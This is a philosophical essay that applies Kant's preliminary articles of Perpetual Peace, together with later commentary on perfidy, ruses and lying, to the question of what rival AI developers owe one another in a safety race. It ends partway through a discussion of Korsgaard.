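# Kant's Preliminary Articles of Perpetual Peace as Limits on Conduct Toward Rival AI Developers

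## Kant's six articles and the competition among AI developers

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant set out what states would have to do to end war for good. The essay begins with six prohibitions, the "preliminary articles", which Kant thought states had to observe before a lasting peace could exist. He held that three of the six bind a state immediately and in all circumstances, even during a war.

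Companies racing to build advanced AI face a difficulty related to that of states at war. A developer that holds back for safety may lose ground to a competitor that does not, and it is then easy to conclude that nobody owes restraint to a rival who shows none. Kant's articles are relevant to that conclusion because he distinguished duties that may be postponed from duties that may not. Companies are not states and are not at war, so applying the articles to them extends his argument, and his text does not guarantee that the extension works.

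### An essay in the form of a treaty

Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* just after France and Prussia had made peace at Basel. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, points out that their agreement contained secret reservations of the kind his first article forbids. Others had proposed plans for general peace before him. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed a federation of Europe's Christian rulers with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and an army, and Rousseau had brought that plan to a wider public. Kant's essay was probably the greatest literary success of his life. According to Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, it had reached its tenth edition by the time he died, nine years after it was published.

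Kant laid out the essay like an international treaty of the period, with preliminary articles, definitive articles, supplements (one of them a "secret article") and an appendix. In diplomacy, preliminary articles fixed the terms on which the parties would negotiate a final settlement, and Kant's serve a similar purpose. His three definitive articles describe the institutions of peace: every state is to have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with separated powers; free states are to join in a federation; and every state is to receive foreign visitors without hostility. The preliminary articles instead list things to stop doing, so Kleingeld calls them negative conditions of peace and the definitive articles positive ones.

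Institutions are what bring peace, but Caranti argues that the preliminary articles make the transition easier or, more modestly, keep matters from getting so bad in the meantime that no transition is possible. He compares them to an anaesthetic before surgery, which cures nothing and would do harm if the doctor stopped there, but which the operation depends on. The comparison also explains why Kant bans the use of poisoners, which looks like the kind of rule he mocked Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel for offering because it made war tidier without ending it. On Caranti's reading, the ban is meant to protect a future peace, and any gain in humanity during the war is incidental.

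Scholars disagree about how long the articles stay in force. Kant settled for a voluntary league of states with no power to coerce its members. Caranti concludes that the danger of war never wholly disappears under such a league, so the preliminary articles never become obsolete. Kleingeld reads the league as a first step toward a true state of states, which would presumably do much of what the articles do. On both readings, the articles apply to parties that have no common authority yet.

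### The six preliminary articles

In plain words, and with the main reason that Kant gives for each, the articles are these:

1. A peace treaty is void if a party signs it while secretly keeping back grounds for a future war. Such an agreement is only a truce, because peace means the end of all hostilities.
2. No state may acquire another independent state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A state is a society of people and not a piece of property, so nobody but the society itself may dispose of it.
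3. States must in time abolish their standing armies. An army that is always ready for war threatens the neighbours and draws them into a competition in numbers that has no limit, until peace costs more than a short war would.
4. No state may take on debt for the sake of its quarrels abroad. Easy credit gives rulers a war chest larger than any treasury, and the bankruptcy that must eventually follow harms states that had no part in the borrowing.
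5. No state may interfere by force in the constitution or government of another. Doing so violates the rights of a people struggling with its own troubles and makes the independence of every state insecure.
6. No state at war may commit acts that would make trust impossible in a later peace, such as using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, or inciting treason on the other side. Some confidence in the enemy's character has to survive the war, or nobody could ever conclude a peace.

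Kant attaches exceptions or additions to some of these articles. Article 5 does not protect a state that has already split into two parts, each claiming the whole, since he regards that condition as anarchy and allows outsiders to help one side. Article 4 allows borrowing for roads, settlements and food stores. Under article 3, he adds that a hoard of money would alarm neighbouring states as much as an army does, and might provoke them to attack first, if its size were not so hard to discover.

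After listing the articles, Kant sorts them into two classes. Articles 1, 5 and 6 are strict prohibitions (*leges strictae*). They hold regardless of circumstances, and a ruler must obey them at once. Articles 2, 3 and 4 are wide prohibitions (*leges latae*), which a ruler may take time to carry out, as long as the delay serves the rule's purpose and is not a way of abandoning it. A government that promises to disband its army someday but never intends to do so therefore violates article 3.

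Kant illustrates the delay only with article 2, where restoring a state's freedom too hastily might defeat the aim. He does not explain why the other articles fall where they do. One plausible explanation, inferred from the list, is that the strict articles forbid acts a ruler can refrain from immediately, whereas armies, debts and annexed territories already exist and take years to unwind. This explanation fits imperfectly, because a ruler could also stop taking on new war debt immediately, yet Kant puts article 4 among the wide prohibitions.

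### The state of nature between states

All six articles presuppose what philosophers call a state of nature, in which the parties affect one another but no common judge can settle their disputes with the force of law. The opposite is a lawful condition, in which there are common public rules and an authority to apply them. Citizens of a functioning state live in a lawful condition with each other, but Kant thought that states were still in a state of nature among themselves.

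Kant writes that states go to war because they have no court to hear their disputes, and that victory does not settle who was in the right. Each state is judge in its own case. He concludes that neither side in a war can be called unjust in the legal sense, since nobody has the standing to give that verdict. Nor can a war be a punishment, because only a superior can punish, and states have no superior.

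A state of nature is dangerous even when nobody is fighting. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (Jonathan Bennett's plain-English version, 2010), Kant says that a neighbour who stands under no law wrongs me without doing anything to me, because his lawlessness is a permanent threat that deprives me of a security I am entitled to. As Kleingeld explains, Kant did think people were prone to violate each other's freedom, but his argument requires only that free agents *could* do so and that nothing reliably prevents them.

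Kant allows me to treat a neighbour as an enemy until he gives me security, and to insist that he either join me under common laws or move out of reach. The second permission does not hold between states, because a state already has its own legal order and other states may not force it into a larger one. On Kleingeld's interpretation, forcing it would override the citizens who make its laws together. States can therefore spend a very long time beside neighbours whom they cannot fully trust and may not force into court. The commentators Eberl and Niesen, whom Caranti cites, treat this as a distinct phase between the pure state of nature and real international law, in which states observe the preliminary articles to some extent.

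So the strict prohibitions are duties toward a party one is otherwise entitled to regard as an enemy. That makes them interesting for a competition in which the parties distrust each other and would wait indefinitely if they waited for trust before behaving well.

### The rival developers in December 2026

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two overlapping races in AI, one among a handful of companies and another between the United States and China. In June 2026 he found that neither was meaningfully regulated. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, was backed by six leading companies but had no power to regulate them. The American government's testing centre had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than one senior researcher at a top laboratory is paid. Unlike states, companies answer to national courts, which limits how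 far Kant's account of states applies to them.

Few companies lead the corporate race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three real contenders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. The lead changes often. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index from the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 3 December it led all other publicly available systems on a different index, which Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

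China has far more developers. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and Gul judges that they compete with one another as fiercely as with anyone abroad. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run, so anyone with enough computing power can host and modify the model. They can have ordinary business reasons for doing so. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days, and it had to stop taking subscribers. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let the model spread on other companies' machines.

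Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by counting the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the division between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. The gap also varies with the task. In cybersecurity, the top open-weight model, from Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed ones, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Competitors see only the released models and have to guess about the others.

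Unlike Kant's states, which knew their neighbours, an AI developer cannot be sure who its competitors are. The food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and Gul reports that the model was among the three most used on a major marketplace by the end of the month. If a developer will show restraint only when every rival does, its restraint depends on firms it may not have heard of.

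"Defection" among these companies means failing to observe a safety norm or agreement that the others observe. One old candidate for such a norm is the race-avoidance principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), under which developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. A more specific norm might resemble a current practice at Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of a single underlying model, one available to everybody with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and one that organisations must apply to use. If the leading developers all agreed to work this way, a company that sold an equally capable model to anyone without safeguards would be defecting. Today neither doing that nor publishing a model's weights is defection, because neither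 breaks an agreement that the developers share, although publishing weights makes safeguards hard to maintain. Being ahead of the other companies, or trying to be, is not defection either.

### Which duties wait for the rival

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race between states toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma. Each state can cooperate by holding back or defect by building superintelligence. Both would rather cooperate, but if one defects, the other does better to defect too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. The trust dilemma has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither state can improve on by changing course alone: both hold back, or both race. A state that believes its rival will hold back will hold back itself.

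*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a security dilemma could arise merely because the first to reach superintelligence might dominate everyone else. In such a dilemma, each side's precautions look like threats to the others. Kant saw the same mechanism in standing armies. A winner might end the anarchy between states, but it would do so by dominating them, which is far from a lawful condition.

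Both works concern states, and in both, the prudent choice depends heavily on what the rival does or seems likely to do. Kant's strict prohibitions, by contrast, apply whatever the rival does. His wide prohibitions allow more latitude, but he ties the permission to delay to the purpose of the rule, so a further argument is needed to show that a developer may put off a duty *because* its rivals have not yet acted. The remaining question is which duties toward a rival depend on the rival's conduct.

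Nobody seems to have put that question to AI companies in Kant's terms. The closest published use of his theory appears to be Carayannis and Draper's proposal for a Universal Global Peace Treaty, under which states would formally end war among themselves, partly to prevent a war for world domination by a superintelligence or by a state that controls one. They take from Kant the ideal of a perpetual peace founded on cosmopolitanism and a democratic state of states. That ideal belongs with the institutions of the definitive articles and does not settle how companies should treat each other before such a treaty exists.

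Suppose a developer learns that a competitor has secretly dropped a safety test that both had promised to run. The developer could respond by dropping the test too, publishing a false account of its own results, or paying one of the competitor's engineers to wreck a training run. On Kant's division, the competitor's breach does not justify all three responses equally. Bribing the engineer resembles the incitement to treason that article 6 forbids even in war, while dropping the test may be closer to keeping an army for as long as the neighbours keep theirs. The false account is harder to place, because none of the six articles mentions lying as such.

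## Why acts that destroy trust are forbidden even in war

Article 6 is the only preliminary article about how to fight, and Kant defends it at greater length than any of the others. He fits the defence into a single paragraph, with digressions. Put in order, it goes roughly as follows:

1. States resort to war because no court exists that could settle their disputes with the force of law.
2. So a war has to be able to end in an agreement between the two sides.
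3. Enemies can reach an agreement only if each keeps some confidence in how the other thinks.
4. Certain means of fighting destroy that confidence. They also outlast the war, because states that have begun to use them go on doing so in peacetime.
5. Without any confidence, enemies can make no peace, and the fighting turns into a war of extermination. That could bring perpetual peace only in a graveyard for the whole human race.
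6. States must never fight such a war, so they must never use the means that lead to it.

Kant takes the second step for granted and states the others.

### How well the steps hold up

Step 1 describes rulers' motives for fighting too favorably. Kant complains that a ruler who does not answer to citizens can start a war for trivial reasons, as a sort of amusement. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that no higher authority can stop the fighting and give a verdict. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher who has written widely on Kant's legal thought, makes that claim in the University of Toronto's *'Completely misunderstood'*, where he says that force decides everything in war and that which side wins does not depend on who is in the right.

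Kant also denies that a war can be a punishment, which matters because a state that thought it was punishing a criminal might conclude that it owed the criminal no good faith. Some philosophers doubt that a view of war like Kant's can allow any wars. Jeff McMahan, in a comment printed in Ripstein's *Rules for Wrongdoers* (2021), objects that Ripstein's claims about settling disputes by force entail pacifism. Filieri argues from Kant's philosophy of history that if peace is a duty, war cannot be a right. These objections don't undermine Article 6, since it applies to states that are already fighting, whether or not they should be.

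Step 2 holds even for wars that end when one side collapses, unless the winner leaves nobody to deal with. Even an unconditional surrender, such as Germany's in 1945, requires trust. Soldiers who lay down their arms have to expect to survive, and the troops who come to disarm them have to believe the surrender is genuine. This is presumably why Kant's list includes breaking the terms of a surrender.

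Step 3 of Kant's argument holds as long as "some confidence" doesn't mean a great deal of it. Enemies who detest each other still make agreements when both profit from keeping them, or when each can check what the other does. Inspections reduce the trust an agreement needs but don't remove the need for it, because inspectors rely on a promise of safe conduct and mostly see what their hosts show them.

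Step 4 is the weakest. Kant writes that the forbidden means inevitably lead to a war of extermination, but states have used assassins and bought traitors in many wars and made peace afterwards. In *Law-of-War Perfidy*, the legal scholar Watts (2014) makes the more careful claim that a single betrayal *can* permanently damage the possibility of humane dealings between enemies. He points out that medieval codes of honour allowed endless blood feuds to avenge a knight killed by treachery.

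Kant's other claim, that these practices carry over into peacetime, is more plausible. A government that has recruited poisoners still has them when the war ends. Kant's example is spying, but his sentence is hard to follow and the translations differ. The older English version presents spying as a practice that lasts into peace. A modern translation leaves room for the opposite reading, that spying is a milder case because it only exploits a dishonour already present in other people.

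Step 5 leaves out the mere truce of article 1, in which enemies who do not trust each other stop shooting, rearm and wait. Acts that led to an endless truce of this kind would still defeat the purpose of the articles. But such a truce is not extermination, so a ban based on the horror of extermination does not cover the acts that lead to it.

The remaining step in Kant's argument is from forbidding a war of extermination to forbidding the means that lead to it. If a single poisoning made such a war certain, nobody could defend the poisoning. But if it only slightly raises the risk, a general who expects it to save thousands of lives can ask why the ban has no exceptions. Kant needs either a much stronger prediction than the evidence supports or a different kind of reason.

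### Section 57 of the Doctrine of Right

Kant returned to the subject two years later in *The Science of Right* (1797), usually called the *Doctrine of Right*. Section 57 covers right during war, which he admits is the hardest part of international law. War is a lawless condition, so a law for it seems contradictory. He quotes Cicero's remark that the laws are silent in the midst of arms.

Kant's solution is to define right in war as fighting only on principles that always leave states able to quit the state of nature and enter a lawful condition. This repairs two of the weak steps in the essay. Kant no longer has to show that treachery ends in extermination, only that it keeps states from entering a lawful condition, even if the result is just a long armed truce. And since he holds that states have a duty to leave the state of nature, he has a reason to forbid treachery that does not depend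 on how many people die.

States therefore may not fight wars of punishment, extermination or subjugation. An occupying army may demand contributions but may not plunder, and it should give receipts so that the burden can be shared fairly once there is peace. A state under attack may defend itself by any means except certain "malignant and perfidious" ones that would destroy the confidence a lasting peace requires.

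Kant's list of these means differs from the one in article 6. Both include assassins and poisoners, and he now suggests counting snipers who ambush individuals with them. He leaves out breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason, perhaps only because he is giving examples. He adds clear prohibitions on using spies and on employing agents to spread false news. The prohibition on spies has obvious implications for espionage among developers.

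The entry on false news helps with a case that was hard to classify under article 6, in which a developer publishes a false account of its own test results. Kant must have put false news on the list because it damages the trust that a peace would need, and not merely because it is false. In the introduction to the same book, he counts telling other people things, true or untrue, among our innate freedoms, since it is up to them whether to believe us. In law, he says, an untruth counts as a lie only if it directly infringes somebody's right, as when a person falsely claims that a contract exists.

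Section 57 gives a second reason, which is absent from the essay. Using the forbidden means would make subjects unfit to be citizens, and a state that used its subjects this way would make itself unfit to count as a person with equal rights among other states. Kant does not explain why. Perhaps it is because citizens of a republic share in making public laws and have to live by them, whereas a professional poisoner has made a habit of acting against such laws.

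The guess that such acts make people unfit to be citizens does not explain every act Kant forbids. He forbids a state to hire even foreigners as assassins, and their fitness to be its citizens is hardly its concern, though one could say that the official who hires them is corrupted too. The guess is also psychologically doubtful, since plenty of retired spies seem to have been unremarkable citizens. It is still interesting because it gives a reason against poisoning even when the enemy never finds out and no trust is destroyed, since the person who carried it out has still become a poisoner.

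### The ban as a prediction

On one reading of Kant, the ban rests on a prediction that treachery will destroy trust the parties will later need. His claim about what such means "would inevitably" bring about supports this reading. A small example with invented numbers shows how the prediction works and where it fails.

Two rival developers are considering a pact under which each declares the results of its safety tests. The pact gains each side 10 if the other's declarations are true and costs it 30 if they are false. If *p* is a developer's confidence that the other's next declaration is true, signing is worthwhile only when

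10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 0.75.

Honest parties make a false declaration 2% of the time, by mistake, and dishonest ones 50% of the time. Each side starts out 90% sure that the other is honest. Its confidence in the next declaration is then

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932,

or about 93%, and the pact is well worth signing. Now one declaration turns out to have been false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the party who made it is honest falls to

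(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.26.

Confidence in the next declaration falls to about 63%, and the pact is lost. The table also shows what happens if the other side then makes true, verifiable declarations.

| What the other side has seen | Probability of honesty | Confidence in next declaration | Expected value of pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 93% | +7.3 |
| One exposed falsehood | 26% | 63% | −4.9 |
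| The falsehood, then one verified truth | 41% | 70% | −2.1 |
| The falsehood, then two verified truths | 58% | 78% | +1.1 |

One falsehood does so much damage because honest parties rarely state one. It divides the odds of honesty by 25, while each verified truth slightly less than doubles them, so full recovery takes five truths. If honest parties made mistakes 10% of the time instead of 2%, the pact would barely survive the first falsehood, with confidence at about 76%.

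So on these numbers the loss is severe but not permanent, which fits Watts's "can" better than Kant's "inevitably". But recovery requires both sides to keep making declarations and checking them after the pact is no longer worth signing. If they stop at that point, confidence stays at 63% indefinitely, which is much closer to what Kant feared.

This kind of forecast cannot support a prohibition without exceptions. If nobody exposes the false declaration, confidence stays where it was, and the forecast gives no reason not to make it. If confidence was already below 75%, there is no pact for another lie to prevent. And a developer that expects to win the race may think it will never need its rivals' trust again. The forecast explains why treachery is usually unwise, but Kant made article 6 a strict prohibition.

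### The ban as a matter of principle

Ripstein (2021), in *Ius In Bello I*, bases the stronger claim on the principle on which the treacherous party acts. His main example is a false surrender, in which soldiers raise a white flag and then open fire when the enemy comes forward to take them prisoner. The white flag is useful to them only because fights can be stopped by agreement, and they use it to keep fighting. In *Rules for Wrongdoers*, he describes perfidy as turning the possibility of peace into a weapon of war, which leaves no way out of the war.

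If enemies were entitled to act on the soldiers' principle, no signal could count as a surrender and no message as an offer to negotiate, so a rightful relation between them would be impossible. A particular false surrender may do no lasting damage, because enough trust survives it or every witness dies, but the soldiers have still acted on a principle that is incompatible with peace.

Kant's appendix to the essay supports this reading. He grants that two peoples who attack each other with force and deceit may do *each other* no injustice, because both are equally badly disposed and get what they deserve. But he says they still commit a more general injustice by denying all respect to the concept of right, the only possible basis for perpetual peace. He also tells rulers to act on the duty of right whatever the physical consequences, so it would be odd if he had made one of his strictest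 prohibitions depend on a forecast of consequences. He probably believed the forecast too, and saw no need to choose between it and duty as grounds for the prohibition.

The principle applies equally to aggressors and defenders. Ripstein compares the rules of war to other rules that bind people even when they should not be doing the activity at all. An unlicensed driver must still stop at a red light, and a kidnapper has further duties toward the child he should never have taken. On this view, the rules do not permit an aggressor to fight, and breaking them adds to the wrong it is already committing. A false surrender is the same wrong whichever side commits it, though this does not settle what the victim may do in reply.

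Oona Hathaway, another commentator in *Rules for Wrongdoers*, finds this foundation incomplete at best. She thinks Ripstein neglects the voluntary nature of international law, in which states accept limits that hurt them in the short run because the limits serve their long-term interests. This may well better explain why the laws of war apply to both sides, but it would not help much with AI developers, who have signed no convention about how to treat one another. If anything binds them before they sign one, it has to be a reason like Ripstein's or a prediction about how their conduct will affect trust.

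Christopher Kutz's criticism bears more directly on what makes treachery wrong. In *The Problem of Perfidy and the Failure of Forms*, he suggests that Ripstein, by focusing on perfidy, puts too much weight on negotiated peace. Kutz holds that breaking trust and acting without honour are wrong in themselves, whatever their effect on a future treaty. He still strongly agrees with Ripstein that the ethics of war rests on politics, so he does not treat it as private morality on a larger scale.

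Kant's wording gives Kutz some support. In article 6 he calls the forbidden means "dishonorable stratagems" and vile in themselves before he predicts any consequences. His list of these means also supports Kutz. Breaking a surrender agreement fits Ripstein's account exactly, but a poisoner makes no offer of peace and abuses no white flag. Poisoning may breach the trust that victims have to place in their cooks and servants, but that general kind of trust has little to do with ending a war.

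Kutz has difficulty saying which deceptions in war are wrong. Armies mislead each other constantly, and almost nobody thinks a general who builds dummy tanks has behaved dishonourably. Ripstein can easily explain this, because he denies that perfidy is a special case of a general ban on deceit. Kutz would have to say that the enemy never had any reason to trust the tanks. That is a good answer, but it makes the wrongness of a deception depend entirely on which kinds of trust an enemy is entitled to.

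### Perfidy and ruse

Lawyers distinguished perfidy from other deceit long before Kant. Watts quotes the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who held in 1737 that every kind of deceit is lawful in war except perfidy, because once one side has made the other a promise, the two are no longer enemies as far as that promise goes. The older law of war followed the same principle. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse*, "treacherous" killing meant killing by abuse of a protected relationship, such as a flag of truce, a surrender or a claim to medical care, but not by exploiting what an enemy ordinarily expects on a battlefield.

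Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the modern definition of perfidy. As the Case Matrix Network quotes it, a party commits perfidy when it leads its adversary to believe that international law requires one of them to protect the other, and intends to betray that confidence. Pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce would qualify, as would wearing United Nations emblems as a disguise. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help.

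A ruse misleads the enemy without abusing any such protection. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permissible. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that a ruse must not break any other rule of humanitarian law. The law today is therefore more lenient on misinformation than Kant, who forbade using agents to spread false news.

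The invented pact helps explain why ruses do so little harm to trust. If honest and dishonest parties use decoys equally often, discovering a decoy gives no evidence of whether the other party is honest, and confidence stays at 93%. False surrenders are different because honest parties do not stage them. Whether a practice counts as a ruse or as an act that destroys trust therefore depends partly on what everybody expects, and could change if expectations changed.

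Critics complain that the legal definition has become too narrow. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, but not perfidy itself. *Treachery and Perfidy*, an American military training text, notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross sought an absolute ban but could not find enough support. The Statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower still, since a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network mentions only killing and wounding. Soldiers who fake a truce to slip away or move their guns to better ground may therefore escape the prohibition.

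Watts argues that states have turned a principle any soldier could understand into a technical formula for lawyers and courts. The formula makes prosecution easier, but he thinks it no longer protects good faith between enemies, as it was meant to. Kant's reasoning supports him. A faked truce that kills nobody makes the next truce just as hard to arrange as one that ends in a massacre, because in both cases the enemy learns not to trust a white flag.

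The Trojan horse shows how far apart the two standards can be. In the story, as Onishi retells it in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, the Greeks hide soldiers inside the horse, leave it as a gift from the gods, and appear to sail home. Neither the gift nor the departure involved a claim to legal protection, so the trick would probably count as a ruse under article 37. But the Trojans opened their gates because they thought the war was over, and faking the end of a war comes very close to what Kant wanted to forbid.

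Competing AI developers fall outside all of these legal definitions because they do not kill or capture each other's staff. Even the definition proposed for military systems in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* covers only deception that ends in human harm, and it depends on the bad faith of the people who design or operate the systems. The structure of the wrong might carry over to companies, but this is an inference from Kant and Ripstein that neither draws.

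A developer might send its rivals a false warning of a dangerous flaw, through a channel they all set up for safety alerts, so that they halt their training runs while it catches up. This would exploit their willingness to cooperate on safety, much as a false surrender exploits the enemy's willingness to stop shooting. If the rivals discovered the lie, they would distrust the next genuine warning, but on Ripstein's account the lie would be wrong even if nobody ever discovered it. Hiding a release date or giving a new model a misleading code name is not comparable, because although rivals may guess wrong, the developer never invited them to trust it.

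## Whether a rival's breach releases the other side

Even if perfidy is wrong whichever side commits it, its victim might claim the right to respond with perfidy. Kant addresses this claim in section 42 of the *Doctrine of Right*, where he seems at first to give two incompatible answers.

### The mistreated garrison

In Section 42, which is about leaving the state of nature, Kant says that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless the other guarantees to do the same. Nor does he have to wait until he is robbed, because he can see in himself the general human inclination to play the master over others. According to Kant, people who intend to stay in the state of nature do each other no wrong even when they fight, since whatever one may do the other may do too, as if they had agreed on it.

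Kant still considers it wrong to retaliate by cheating, although a developer could read this passage as permission. He gives the example of a besieged fortress whose garrison surrenders on agreed terms. Besiegers who break those terms and mistreat the soldiers as they march out cannot complain of a wrong if their own men later suffer the same treatment. Yet Kant adds that all such acts are wrong in the highest degree, because they strip the concept of right of its validity and hand everything over to savage violence, as though by law.

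Kant uses the case to illustrate a distinction between formal and material wrong. Presumably an act is materially wrong when it denies a particular party something that party has a claim to, and formally wrong when the principle behind it could not belong to any lawful order. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, puts the contrast in terms of injury, much as Kant's appendix to *Perpetual Peace* does. On this account, the injuries of feuding parties cancel out, but both parties still injure right itself.

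Suppose two litigants both submit forged documents. Neither can fairly complain about the other, but it would be odd to infer that the forgeries were acceptable, since each litigant also owed the court the truth, and his opponent's forgery did not cancel that duty. Similarly, in the garrison case, the besiegers lose their own right to complain by breaking the terms, but they cannot release anyone from the duty to respect a surrender, because that duty was never owed to them alone.

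The comparison is imperfect, because states in the state of nature have no court to which they could owe anything, and "right itself" is not a person who can be injured in the usual way. But Kant says that these betrayals overthrow the rights of human beings generally, and that claim has a fairly concrete meaning. The next garrison that wants to surrender, perhaps in a war between other states, needs its enemy to believe that surrender terms will be kept. Those soldiers have cheated nobody, and neither side in the first war can waive their interest for them.

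The soldiers who suffer the retaliation are harder to account for, because they may not be the men who mistreated the first garrison. Kant forbids an occupying army to plunder a conquered people because their state waged the war and they did not. By that principle, the second garrison has grounds to object to the retaliation even if its government has none, although Kant does not draw this conclusion. The point matters for AI developers, since much of the harm from a broken safety promise could fall on people who work for neither company.

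This can be reconciled with the guarantee that Kant demanded at the start of the section if he permits force against a neighbour who offers no security as a way to bring both sides under common laws. He says that people who simply want to stay in the lawless condition are also in the wrong in the highest degree. Betraying a surrender cannot serve that purpose, because it makes common laws harder to reach. On this reading, a party without a guarantee need not respect its rival's possessions, but it must still respect the means of ending the conflict.

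### The unjust enemy

In section 60, Kant asks what a state may do to an "unjust enemy", though in *Perpetual Peace* he had denied that anyone could declare either side in a war unjust. He admits that the phrase is redundant, since the state of nature is itself a condition of injustice. But his definition now requires no judge. An unjust enemy is a state whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is the violation of public treaties.

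In the translation in Orend (1999), *Kant's Just War Theory*, a state's rights against such an enemy are unlimited in quantity or degree but limited in quality. The state may use any means that is permissible in itself, as far as its strength allows, and no others. For Kant, then, a state may fight harder when the other side breaks its treaties, but it still may not use assassination or false news.

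Commentators disagree about how much force this permits. Orend argues that Kant accepted the idea of a just war, contrary to many earlier readers, some of whom took him for a pacifist. He starts from Kant's view that coercion is legitimate when it counters a hindrance to freedom. States have rights, no international authority reliably protects them, and armed force is the most effective protection available, so a state may fight when another seriously violates its rights. Orend does not find two traditional restraints in Kant, that a war should have some chance of success and that its expected benefits should be proportionate to its harms.

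Shell also thinks that Kant was less averse to force than his reputation suggests and would even allow pre-emptive war. The text supports her, since Kant says that a neighbour's military preparations create a right of prevention, and that in the state of nature even a formidable growth in a neighbour's power can justify an attack.

Shell also explains why Kant gives no rule of proportion for war. Proportion applies to punishment, where the penalty must fit the crime, but a state at war is preserving itself and has no authority to punish. The limits on its conduct come from the need for future trust. Orend is less careful here, because he counts punishing the violator among the purposes of a just war, though Kant expressly rules that out.

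Allowing force without limit of degree is a problem for anyone who wants to use Kant to restrain AI developers. For companies, it would presumably mean competing against a treaty-breaker with no limit on spending or speed. If speed is what makes the race dangerous, Section 60 does not address the main danger, because it restricts only the kinds of means. A limit on degree would have to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from what a developer owes to people outside the contest.

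### Why both sides have the same rule

Ripstein's example of the unlicensed driver, who must still stop at a red light, shows that a rule can bind a wrongdoer. A party whose rival has cheated has been wronged, so it is more like a licensed driver whom somebody has just hit. Ripstein's claim that the rules of war are prohibitions and not permissions still applies to that party. The ban on perfidy forbids using the possibility of peace as a weapon, and a victim who fakes a surrender does that just as much as an aggressor who fakes one. If the rules were permissions, one might think that a cheat forfeits his and that his victim gains more.

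McMahan (2021), in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, accepts Ripstein's account of perfidy, although he thinks the two sides in a war are often far from morally equal. In his view, soldiers who defend their country by permissible means are not legitimate targets, so an aggressor's troops can hardly fight at all without breaking the rule against attacking illegitimate targets. When they kill a defender, he says, it is nothing like an unlicensed driver making a flawless three-point turn. But he agrees that both sides can refrain from perfidy, and that an aggressor who engages in it commits a further wrong.

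One of McMahan's examples helps in deciding how to treat a treacherous rival. Aggressors losing a battle in a remote jungle decide to surrender because they know that taking prisoners will slow the defenders and expose them to an ambush. A spy warns the defenders. McMahan thinks they are permitted to refuse the surrender and keep fighting. But he agrees with Ripstein that if the aggressors expose themselves to fire while trying to surrender, it would be wrong to use that opportunity to attack them.

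So the defenders may decline to cooperate, but they may not exploit the enemy's reliance on the convention, even when the enemy is relying on it in bad faith. Likewise, a developer that distrusts a rival's offer of a safety pact would be free to refuse it, but not to sign it in order to catch the rival off guard.

### Korsgaard on lying to a liar

Many lies are not perfidious, so plain lying needs separate treatment. In a 1797 essay, Kant notoriously held that one may not lie even to a murderer at the door who asks whether his intended victim is inside. *The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) uses Kant's own theory to defend that lie, and its conclusion bears on how to deal with any deceiver.

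She begins with the formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. On her reading, a maxim fails if the action would stop achieving its purpose once everyone with that purpose performed it. Most lies fail this test. For example, if everyone who needed cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop believing such promises.

But the murderer has presumably hidden his purpose and thinks the householder does not know it, so he would believe the answer even if everybody always lied to murderers. The maxim therefore passes. It also passes Kant's publicity test, under which a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not succeed once openly declared. A householder could tell the whole town that he will lie to hide a victim, and the next murderer would still assume that the householder had not recognised him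 as a murderer. Korsgaard says the murderer's own deception has put him in "a morally unprotected position".

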